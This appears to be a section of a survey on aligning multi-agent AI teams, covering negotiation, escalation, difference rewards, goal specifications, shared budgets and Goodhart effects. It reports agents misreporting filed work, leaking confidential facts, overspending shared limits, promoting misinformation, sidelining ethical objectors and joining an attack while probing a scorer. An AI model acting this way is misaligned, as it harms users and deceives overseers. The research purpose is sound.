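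Kierans and colleagues' simulations show that misalignment rises with the number of conflicting goals and is highest when agents are spread evenly among them. These results mostly follow from the formula. The measure is useful because it scores each area separately, so it can show that two agents agree about spending but conflict about deadlines. But it gives every agent equal weight. The score would be the same whether a reviewer can lock the release or only comment on it, though a reviewer that can lock it has far more effect. The measure also doesn't show whether a conflict helps the team, as a careful reviewer's resistance sometimes does.

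### Fixed weights, negotiation and asking a person

If exchanging information does not settle a conflict, the release team could use weights fixed in advance, let the agents negotiate, or ask a person.

Fixed central weights work best when the principals have similar beliefs and the team makes many similar decisions. Every agent can apply the same rule without waiting for the others, and the manager can inspect it beforehand. If the builder and the reviewer score delays and open flaws on the same scale, they have no reason to keep reversing each other's changes. The main objection is that someone has to choose the weights before knowing what will happen. Critch and Russell's cake example shows that principals with different beliefs may both prefer another policy to one with fixed weights, each judging by its own expectations. Weights that suit an ordinary week may also be wrong during an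 attack, though the manager could define a separate set for each situation.

Negotiation is more attractive when the agents know about options the manager doesn't. The reviewer may need only one part of the slow check, and the builder may have a free server overnight, so they could run that part without delaying the release. Fixed weights would not have revealed this option. But agents do not reliably find such agreements. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, agents for buyers and sellers reached 175 valid contracts, and in 73 of them they missed terms that would have made at least one side better off without making the other worse off. Teams of four did worse than teams of two. Agents also often revealed the limits their principals had set, or said they had filed documents when they had not.

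A successful negotiation can also harm a principal in ways the contract doesn't show. In a dispute about a service failure, both sides filed the same settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed the confidential cause of the failure while negotiating, and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. Negotiation therefore needs rules that don't depend on the agents' skill or honesty. In the same experiments, a sealed-bid auction that always awarded the contract to the highest authorised bid prevented deceptive bidders from gaining.

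The main objection to negotiation is that the agreement may reflect which agent bargains better or can block the other, rather than what matters most to the people they act for. A builder that controls the release could make the reviewer accept a weaker check just by refusing to compromise. The earlier experiments on stated goals showed that agents may also misrepresent their reasons when the wishes of the people they act for conflict.

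Escalating to a person is most valuable when the agents agree on the facts and the remaining question is what the principals want, especially if the action is hard to reverse. The main drawback is that people are slow and have limited attention. Nayebi's analysis therefore treats questions to people as a greater burden than questions to AI agents. If the release team asked the manager about every disagreement, the manager would have little reason to use agents and might start approving requests without reading them.

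To decide when to ask the manager, the team can use the same kind of calculation that Tambe's pilots used for messages. Suppose the agents would choose wrongly 30% of the time, the manager would choose wrongly 10% of the time, and a wrong choice does 100 units of harm. Asking then prevents an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm, which justifies an interruption that does 10. If a wrong choice does only 5 units of harm, asking prevents an average of 1, and the agents should decide for themselves. These probabilities are hard to estimate, so the manager could instead list the decisions that always need approval, such as releasing with a known flaw.

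If the builder writes the question alone, it might ask whether to "remove a redundant check", and the manager might approve without realising that the reviewer disagrees. So the harness could require each agent to state in its own words which option it prefers, what it expects to happen and what evidence it has. While the team waits for an answer, it should keep the option that is easier to reverse. Here that means leaving the check in place, unless a delay would do serious harm.

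Escalation works only if the person the agents ask has authority over the question. If the builder acts for the product manager and the reviewer acts for the head of security, asking only one of those two people would probably settle the question in that person's favour. The agents would have to ask both of them, or someone whose decision both have agreed to accept.

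## Turning the team's objective into instructions and rewards for each agent

A team objective scores the combined outcome of everyone's actions, but each agent controls only its own. So once someone has settled the release team's priorities, each agent still needs an individual objective that applies them to its own work. This objective can be a reward, an instruction or both.

### The same reward for everyone

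The simplest proposal is to give every agent the team's score. If the release earns 10 points, the builder, the reviewer and the cost watcher each get 10, so no agent can gain by doing something that lowers the score. But this makes it hard for an agent to tell what it contributed.

This matters most when developers train agents, because training makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it. Suppose each agent in a team can choose a good option, which adds one point to the team's score, or a bad one, which adds nothing, and its teammates choose at random. In a team of three, an agent needs to try each option about four times to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of half a point. In a team of 101, it needs about 200 tries of each, because the random choices of 100 teammates also change the score. Tumer and Wolpert describe this in *Collectives for the Optimal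 Combination of Imperfect Objects* as a poor signal-to-noise ratio that gets worse as the team grows. Working out how much each agent contributed to a common result is called credit assignment.

A common reward can also encourage free-riding. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" wrote out reasoning and a "Solver" gave the final answer. When the Solver could have answered correctly alone, a common reward still reinforced whatever the Thinker had written.

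Agents with identical objectives also find it hard to plan together if they see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies this problem in a model like Pynadath and Tambe's COM-MTDP, but without messages. The team receives a single reward, but each agent follows its own local policy, which specifies its action after each possible sequence of its own observations. The designer looks for the set of local policies with the highest expected total reward.

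Even tiny problems have a huge number of policies. Suppose the builder and the reviewer each see one of two things every day and then choose one of two actions. Over three days, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of observations, so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 local policies, and the two agents' policies can be paired in about 268 million ways. Over five days, each agent has about 5 × 10¹⁸ policies.

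A single agent with an incomplete view also has many policies, but it can simplify planning by summarising its history in one estimate of the state of the world, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. A team generally has no such summary, because the builder's best action also depends on what the reviewer has seen and will do as a result.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, but only PSPACE-complete for one agent with an incomplete view. So no algorithm can solve every case of the team problem in polynomial time. In their proof, two agents have to tile a floor. Each learns one position and names a tile for it, and they lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same properly laid floor. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of success only if they have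 agreed in advance on a tile for every position. Such an agreement is hard to find because a short description can specify an enormous floor.

This result concerns the worst case and the best possible policies. The release team needs only a good plan, and its members can message each other. But the two tilers can fail even with exactly the same objective if each picks a sensible tile on its own.

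### Difference rewards

A better choice of reward can help with credit assignment. Tumer and Wolpert want an individual objective to have two properties:

- **It is factored.** If the other agents' actions stay fixed, a change in the agent's action improves its individual objective exactly when it improves the team's score.
- **It is learnable.** The agent's own actions affect its objective strongly compared with everyone else's actions.

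The team's score is factored but hard to learn from, and rewarding agents for their own output has the opposite problem. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of agents that earn a reward for each item of waste they bring to a bin. They can easily see their own effect, but such rewards encourage greedy behaviour and may discourage agents from helping each other.

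A difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without the agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(everyone's actions except agent *i*'s).

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so the action that gives the highest team score also gives agent *i* the highest reward. Subtracting it also removes much of the variation that comes from teammates. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version of this reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

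Suppose the payments update has three modules, worth 10, 6 and 3 points to the team. Three building agents each choose one module to finish, and each module counts only once, however many agents finish it. If an agent's reward is the value of the module it finishes, all three choose the 10-point module. The team scores 10, and two of the agents add nothing to the score.

With difference rewards, each of those agents would get 10 − 10 = 0, because the other two would have finished the module anyway. An agent that moved to the second module would raise the team's score to 16 and get 16 − 10 = 6. One of the two agents left on the first module could then move to the third and get 3 instead of 0. The team would then score 19, the agents would get 10, 6 and 3, and none could gain by moving. The table shows the last agent's options when the others have chosen the first and second modules.

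| Module chosen | Reward for own module | Team's score | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 points) | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Second (6 points) | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Third (3 points) | 3 | 19 | 3 |

An agent rewarded with the team's score would also do best to finish the third module here, but it would find this harder to learn. If its teammates chose at random, the team's score after the agent finished the third module could be anywhere from 3 to 19, while the agent's difference reward would be either 0 or 3.

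Difference rewards do not guarantee a good outcome. If all three agents on the first module reacted at the same time, they would all move to the second, and the score would fall to 6. Tumer and Wolpert reduced this kind of disruption by letting only a few agents start learning at each step. A team can also get stuck when an improvement requires two agents to change together. If a new test system is useful only when both the builder and the reviewer adopt it, neither gains by adopting it alone.

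Tumer and Wolpert tested several rewards on a problem with many measuring devices, each with its own error. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the goal was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. In teams of 100, agents rewarded with the team's score had difficulty learning. The best reward compared the team's score with the score expected if the agent had acted as it does on average. With 1,000 agents, this reward did up to twenty times better than a simple search, and it was the only method that made good use of the additional devices. A reward that compares the team's score with the score under a fixed alternative, such as leaving the device out, is easier to calculate but did not make good use of the extra devices.

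### Why difference rewards may not add up

Difference rewards can divide credit misleadingly. If two agents finish the same module, each gets 0, although the team got 10 points. If a module needs both agents, each gets 10, so the rewards add up to twice the team's score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares difference rewards with the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Shapley values always add up to the team's score, but calculating one exactly for a team of *n* agents takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, or more than 500,000 for 20 agents, while a difference reward takes one.

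Shapley values can also give agents the wrong incentive. Suppose two agents have chosen the first module and one has chosen the second. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6. If one of the first two moved to the third module, the team's score would rise from 16 to 19, but that agent's reward would fall from 5 to 3, so it would stay where it was. A developer who wants to divide a fixed reward among agents may prefer Shapley values, but difference rewards are better for getting these agents to spread out.

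### Assigning credit to language models

To calculate a difference reward, a developer has to find out what would have happened without the agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that this requires either running the task again or using a model to predict the result. Li and colleagues ran the task again, with the Solver answering without the Thinker's reasoning, and rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the two results. They could not do the same for the Solver, because without it there would be no answer, so they based its reward on a mixture of the team's result and the Solver's result alone.

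The gains were small and uneven. On one set of mathematics problems, a pair of agents based on a small Qwen2.5 model scored 61% with the new rewards and 60% with a common reward, while a pair based on a larger model scored 77.6% and 75.4%. On a much smaller set, the small-model pair scored 35% with the new rewards, up from 20% with the common reward, but the larger-model pair scored 45%, down from 57.5%. The new method also required extra runs, so the comparison does not show that it was the best use of that computing power.

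Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the need to score extra runs in teams whose members act in a fixed order. Their method works in three steps:

1. It collects a batch of team runs and their scores.
2. It uses a regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each agent's actions add to the score.
3. It samples how later agents would respond if an earlier agent acted differently, and uses the estimates from step 2 to value those responses.

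The method credits each agent both for its own contribution and for its influence on later agents. On science questions, it reduced regret (the reward lost during training compared with the best achievable) by 17% relative to the best comparable method. On Python programming, it reduced regret by 61% relative to giving every agent the same credit.

The basic version assumes that the agents' contributions simply add up. This is doubtful for a reviewer, since finding a flaw may contribute nothing unless the builder repairs it. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore also tried a version that allows for interactions between pairs of agents, and showed in a small game that it could assign credit for these interactions.

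Rewarding a reviewer for its contribution to the team's score raises another difficulty. If an update has no flaws, the team would have scored the same without a reviewer, or slightly better because it would have saved the resources spent on the review. The reviewer's value shows only over many releases, some with serious flaws. A developer who rewarded it for single releases would need to average over enough of them to include the rare disasters.

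### What to write in a goal specification

The release manager is probably using models that another company trained, so must rely mainly on written instructions. The original ten-word instruction left too much unspecified. A usable specification should cover at least the five points in this table.

| What to record | Example for the release team |
|---|---|
| End state | Every customer can pay with the new method by 6 p.m. on Friday. |
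| Priorities | If a serious flaw is still open, delay the release. If only the budget is short, release to fewer customers first. |
| Limits | The team may spend $500 in total, including the agents' running costs. No real card numbers may enter the test system. |
| Completion test | A test payment with each type of card succeeds on the live system, and no finding rated high is open. |
| Who may change the goal | The product manager may change the date. The finance manager must also approve a higher spending limit. |

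The end state should describe a result, not a list of actions. A builder told to "run the tests and deploy" could do both and still leave customers unable to pay. Priorities are useful only if they cover cases where the team cannot meet every goal. The completion test gives all three agents the same standard for stopping, though it can miss what the manager wants. The manager can then add instructions for each agent, such as which findings the reviewer should rate as high, without changing the common entries.

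Other specifications describe how a team runs. The one in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) covers the agents, the messages they may send each other, who decides what, when the agents synchronise, how the system combines their outputs, when work ends, and what happens after a failure. A team could follow such a specification perfectly and still build the wrong thing, so it also needs a goal specification. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 communication protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most leave questions of meaning to prompts and surrounding software, so they don't specify the goal either.

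### Do written instructions help?

Many programmers keep standing instructions for agents in a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from popular software projects that had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written context files. Four combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried the tasks with and without a file.

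| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| A model | 138 from less well-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | 138 from less well-known projects | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files.

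The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. Overviews of the code, which are commonly recommended for such files, did not help the agents find the relevant parts any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out model-written files for now, and to write down only requirements that agents cannot find elsewhere in the project.

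These results do not show that a team needs no goal specification. Each agent in the study already had a detailed description of its task, including the expected behaviour. Many of the original requests for the new tasks had been too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them. The agents also worked on separate tasks, and the study measured success by whether tests passed. If a file told an agent to keep card numbers out of the logs, obeying could increase the cost without improving the score. The study is better evidence against long general introductions than against a short statement of limits and priorities.

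### When individual limits do not add up

A team can exceed a shared limit even if every agent understands its instructions. Suppose the release team has $10 left, and the builder and the reviewer each want to run a test that costs $6. If both agents check the balance before either pays, both checks pass, and the team could spend $12.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a similar problem with a team based on GPT-6 Sol. A planner wrote the plan, an executor ran commands, and a verifier checked the work. The whole team could run 20 commands. Heng ran the task five times in each of several conditions.

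| Condition | Runs that exceeded the limit | Commands per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Median of 70 |
| Team could see the running total | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Harness gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Seeing the total reduced the overspending but did not prevent it. The limit enforced by the harness necessarily prevented overspending, and it did not seem to hurt the work. The team earned an average of 0.874 of the available credit with the limit, compared with 0.860 without it.

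*Global Coherence* is a single-author preprint from a company, Tote AI. Its budget experiment used one model and five runs per condition. A gap of 5 of 5 versus 0 of 5 would be unlikely if enforcement had made no difference, but the experiment cannot show how often teams overspend in general.

The reason the agents exceeded the 20-command limit is also less clear than Heng suggests. He cites a proposition that agents who check a limit separately can exceed it together, as in the example with two $6 tests. But when the agents could see the total, half the runs still used at least 29 commands. By then, the total had been over 20 for some time, so the agents were probably not giving the limit enough weight.

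Heng recommends that every limit shared by several agents have an owner who can refuse an action. In the release team, a cost watcher that only reports the total would be like the visible count. The harness could instead refuse any payment that would take the team over $500, or divide the $500 among the agents in advance. Separate quotas let agents work without consulting each other, but one agent may run out while another has money left.

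Whichever method the manager chooses, the harness has to count what the task is meant to limit. In an earlier version of the experiment, the task was meant to limit shell commands, but the harness limited entries in an internal ledger. This limit made no difference, and the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands.

Similarly, agreements between pairs of agents can conflict when combined. Suppose the builder and the reviewer agree to finish on the same day, and so do the reviewer and the cost watcher. The builder and the cost watcher agree to finish on different days, because both need the same server at the end. The agents can keep any two of these agreements, but not all three. Heng uses a result from database theory to show that checking pairs is enough if the connections between agents form a tree, for example when every agent settles its dates only with an orchestrator that keeps the common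 schedule. If the connections form a loop, as they do between the builder, the reviewer and the cost watcher, someone has to check all the agreements together.

### Situations that look alike

An agent may also fail because its context lacks the fact that determines the right action. On Friday morning, the builder sees the message "review finished", which is the same whether the reviewer approved or rejected the update. If the builder must release an approved update immediately and hold a rejected one, it cannot be sure which to do.

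Heng states the condition as a theorem. An agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation it might receive, at least one action is valid in all the situations that produce that observation. The agent cannot tell these situations apart, so it must choose the same action in all of them, and that action must be valid in each. Conversely, if such an action exists for every observation, the agent can choose it.

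Choosing at random does not solve this problem. If *k* situations look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, its chances of success in those situations add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them its chance is at most 1/*k*. Discussion helps only if some member of the team has the missing fact. The reviewer could tell the builder its verdict, but if neither had access to the verdict, exchanging more messages would not reveal it.

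Heng tested this by giving GPT-6 Sol logs of 60 changes to a setting and asking it to name the current version. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three answers were possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. More reasoning, a second agent to check the answer, and a majority vote of five attempts did not raise the score significantly above chance. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing in 76 of 80 tasks, naming the version from before that event.

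The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and Heng acknowledges that the idea has a long history. The theorem concerns what an agent can guarantee, not how often it will succeed. If reviewers approve 99% of updates, a builder that always releases after "review finished" will usually be right, so the theorem matters most when the rare mistake would be serious.

It also suggests two ways to improve a specification. The manager can supply the missing fact, the reviewer's verdict, or allow an action that is acceptable in both situations, such as holding the release for an hour while the builder asks for the verdict.

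Giving every agent all the available information would fill its context. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, so Heng proposes a simpler procedure that finds a sufficient set, though not always the smallest. A program looks for two situations that appear the same to the agent but allow different actions. It adds a fact that distinguishes them and repeats the search until no such pairs remain. It then removes any unnecessary facts.

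In 200 purchasing projects simulated without language models, this procedure prevented all invalid purchases with 28% of the communication needed to share every fact. It had to run again whenever the rules changed, because a new rule could make a previously irrelevant fact important. In 50 of the projects, a late rule depended on a spending freeze that none of the available facts recorded. The procedure reported that it could not find a sufficient set of facts, and only a new source of information could have supplied what was missing.

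## When the shared goal is a poor proxy for what people want

On Friday the release team runs its completion test. A test payment with each type of card succeeds, no finding rated high is open, and the team has stayed within its $500 budget. All three agents confirm that the goal is met, and the builder releases the update. Over the weekend, the new payment page charges customers twice if they press the button twice. The test didn't reveal this fault because every test payment involved a single press.

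The agents shared a goal, understood it the same way, kept to it and reported honestly. But the manager wanted a release that didn't lose anyone's money, and the completion test was only a proxy for that.

### What agreement is evidence of

The case against relying on the agents' agreement rests on two premises:

1. Confirmation compares the agents with each other.
2. Agents can agree on a goal that departs from the intended one.

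If both are true, agreement among the agents is evidence that they have the intended goal only when their errors are independent or someone checks the goal against what the principal wants.

The first premise holds for an exchange of requests and confirmations, and for a test of whether two agents apply the word "safe" to the same releases. It does not hold if the harness puts the manager's own words into each agent's context, because the agents then compare their goal with a source outside the team. But that source is still the written goal, which was at fault here. The manager could close more of the gap by joining in, for example by judging the same past releases that the agents judge.

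The double charges show that the second premise can be true. How often it is true depends on the task and how carefully someone wrote the goal.

Agreement among agents can be evidence that they have read an instruction correctly, even if their errors are only partly independent. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, and each of three agents has an 80% chance of choosing the intended one. If they choose independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so a unanimous reading is right about 98% of the time (0.512/0.520). If the agents always choose the same reading, their agreement adds no evidence, and a unanimous reading is still right only 80% of the time.

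| How the agents choose a reading | All right | All wrong | Chance that a unanimous reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.512 | 0.008 | 98% |
| Alike half the time, otherwise independently | 0.656 | 0.104 | 86% |
| Always alike | 0.800 | 0.200 | 80% |

Copies of one model probably belong nearer the bottom of the table. Even very different agents make the same mistake if the text they all read leaves something out, as the completion test did. Discussion can also reduce independence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how language models that deliberate together lose facts and converge on one stance, and recommends checking whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement remain after the discussion. A harness could preserve some independence by collecting each agent's interpretation of the goal before the agents see each other's.

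### Value specification and Goodhart's law

Value specification means expressing what people want in a form that a machine can pursue. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates three sources of failure. The objective may leave out something people care about, people may be unable to see whether the system is serving them, and different people may want different things. Fixing one may not improve the others. A completion test that covered double charges would still not help customers whom the company never consulted. LaCroix therefore thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, and that institutions have to keep answering it.

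A proxy that works well at first can also fail once agents start to pursue it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, the number of open security findings may be a fair guide to safety while nobody is trying to reduce it. But if the team needs the number to be zero by Friday, the reviewer can achieve that by rating findings as less serious.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes four ways in which this can happen to a single agent:

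- **Noise:** the measure contains chance errors, so choosing the highest score also favours large errors.
- **Missing factors:** something the measure omits matters little for ordinary plans but dominates the result of extreme ones.
- **A change of regime:** the measure and the goal go together up to a point, and then the relationship changes.
- **A mistaken cause:** the agent changes something that usually accompanies the goal but does not bring it about.

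### Picking the proposal with the best score

Noise alone can make a team overconfident. Suppose the release team writes *n* proposals and chooses the one with the highest score. The proposals' true values *V* are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is *S* = *V* + *N*, where the noise *N* is independent of *V* and has the same distribution.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning proposal scores about 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18. Since value and noise contribute equally to the scores, half of any score is true value on average:

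E[*V* | *S*] = *S*/2.

The winner is therefore worth about 1.09. With 100 proposals, the winner scores about 3.55 and is worth 1.77. Considering more proposals still produces a better winner, but the score overstates its value by more. If the manager requires a value of at least 2, the best-scoring of 100 proposals will usually appear to pass easily, even though its average value is too low.

More scorers help only if their errors differ. If three agents score 100 proposals with independent noise and the team averages their scores, the top proposal scores about 2.90 and has a true value of 2.17. If all three use the same faulty test, the average is as noisy as a single score, and the top proposal's true value is still 1.77.

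Heavy-tailed noise can be worse. Very large errors are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of proposals, but a fault adds a huge and widely varying amount to the other 1%. If the fault affects any of the *n* proposals, the one with the largest error wins regardless of its merits, so the winner is worth 0 on average. The team benefits from its search only if the fault affects none of them, which has probability 0.99ⁿ.

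| Proposals | Winner's score, normal noise | Winner's value, normal noise | Winner's value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

When scoring errors are rare but huge, a team that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals does no better than one that picks a proposal at random. It could do worse if the large errors tend to occur on harmful proposals. For example, a proposal to delete the failing tests might get an excellent score.

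In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how bad the result could be when a very capable agent pursues an objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. They compare an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes with one that knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective. A robot of the first kind would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot of the second kind might rearrange the world into something that no longer supports anything people value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

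They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this type leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The proof concerns one agent that optimises perfectly, so it doesn't predict what three coding agents will do. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known examples of agents exploiting a faulty reward are benign. The proof still suggests caution when a company enlarges a team, because extra agents let the team search through more plans without giving it any more information about what the manager wants.

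### Failures that need several agents

Some failures arise only when several agents optimise at once. In what Manheim calls accidental steering, the agents together push a system into a state that none of them would have reached alone. One of his toy models has a threshold *T*. Each agent *i* controls a quantity *x*ᵢ and tries to increase it. The goal has the value

*G* = *a* + Σ*x*ᵢ if Σ*x*ᵢ ≤ *T*, and *G* = *a* − Σ*x*ᵢ otherwise.

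Suppose each of three release agents sends test payments to the card processor, counted in thousands. More tests find more faults, but the processor blocks the company's account if the total exceeds 10. Let *a* be 0. When each agent sends 3, the total and the value are both 9. When each sends 4, every agent's own measure improves, but the total is 12 and the value is −12.

The agents can confirm their goal perfectly and still cross the threshold, because confirming the goal does not reveal where the threshold is. A harness could enforce a limit, but Manheim notes that people often fail to identify such constraints until something breaks. Difference rewards would not help if the developer calculated them from the number of tests, because any fault in the team's score carries over into the rewards. Manheim gives a real example in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other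 and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all have the same goal. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each, and a server divides its time between them in proportion to their bids. If each bids 1, each gets half the time and has 9 units left for useful work. If each bids 5 to avoid losing out, each still gets half the time but has only 5 left.

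In Manheim's other three types, an opponent may exploit weaknesses in another agent's measure, give that agent false or selected evidence, or take control of the system that agent relies on. For example, a supplier's agent could mislead the release team by reporting only the tests its component had passed.

These models show how failures could happen but don't measure how common they are, and they assume that the agents do not explicitly coordinate. Agents that communicate can fairly easily stop bidding against each other, but they can avoid crossing the threshold only if someone looks at their combined effect on the world.

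### Teams compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of agents keeps the good behaviour of the model it is built on. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team, both based on the same model. In ten, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

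In every task, business results conflicted with ethical behaviour. For example, articles with false information attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Language models graded the proposals on business value and on adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Shen and colleagues evaluated the software by running the finished programs and measuring views, misinformation, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

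With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got high ethics scores, but the difference was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical.

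The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In one run of the news task, a team's documentation listed minimising the spread of misinformation as a goal, but another agent on the team wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles contained misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. In the consultancy, agents sometimes ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them.

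*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. In the sepsis task, the share of cases the system caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents when both used Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

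The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete system less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Other experiments also found that models behave worse, or at least differently, in groups. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out hazardous tasks more often when one agent delegated work to another than when they worked alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others. All six found the harm more acceptable after discussing the dilemmas in pairs or threes.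 Whether that is worse depends on one's moral theory, but a developer who had tested only single models would not have predicted the change.

There are also contrary results. Shen and colleagues found no general gap between single agents and teams for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1's single agents also scored poorly for ethics, and GPT-5-mini's teams struggled to send emails in the right format. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trained one agent to answer users and another to give it feedback, and rewarded both for the same result. The pair produced fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests. A team can therefore improve safety if its developers train it to do so.

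The two studies of Claude teams do not isolate the effect of a shared proxy. In the software tasks, the instructions stated both the business goal and the ethical one, so the team's written goal included ethics. However, Shen and colleagues found that ethical constraints tended to disappear when a manager split a task into parts, which left some agents with a narrower goal than the team's. The consultancy tasks come closer to a poor proxy, because the clients asked for business results and the graders judged ethics separately. But single agents given the same requests still considered ethics, so the requests alone do not explain the gap between teams and single agents.

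The single agent is also an imperfect standard. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. Most people would presumably want the hospital to exceed the budget, but no principal in the experiment said by how much. The results show that teams and single agents make different trade-offs when a task's goals conflict, but may not apply to tasks with compatible goals.

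An incident outside these experiments also suggests that agents may pay too much attention to a measure. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

This finding fits the worry that a common proxy can mislead many agents at once, and it shows that large numbers of agents do not reliably restrain each other. But trying to understand a scorer differs from trying to maximise a score. The finding also doesn't establish whether the agents were jointly committed or each had its own reason to take part. The roughly 500 agents that did not join presumably faced the same scorer, so a common proxy cannot be the whole explanation.

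### Can a different reviewer catch a bad proxy?

One reply to the argument about agreement is that a team can include a reviewer whose model, training and instructions differ from those of the other agents. Its errors should then be less correlated with theirs, so its approval should count for more.

The reply is right about independence, but the reviewer also needs information that the proxy leaves out. A new model that checks the update against the same completion test will approve the double charges. An ordinary reviewer told to look for any way a customer could lose money might find them. The reviewer must also be able to act on what it finds.

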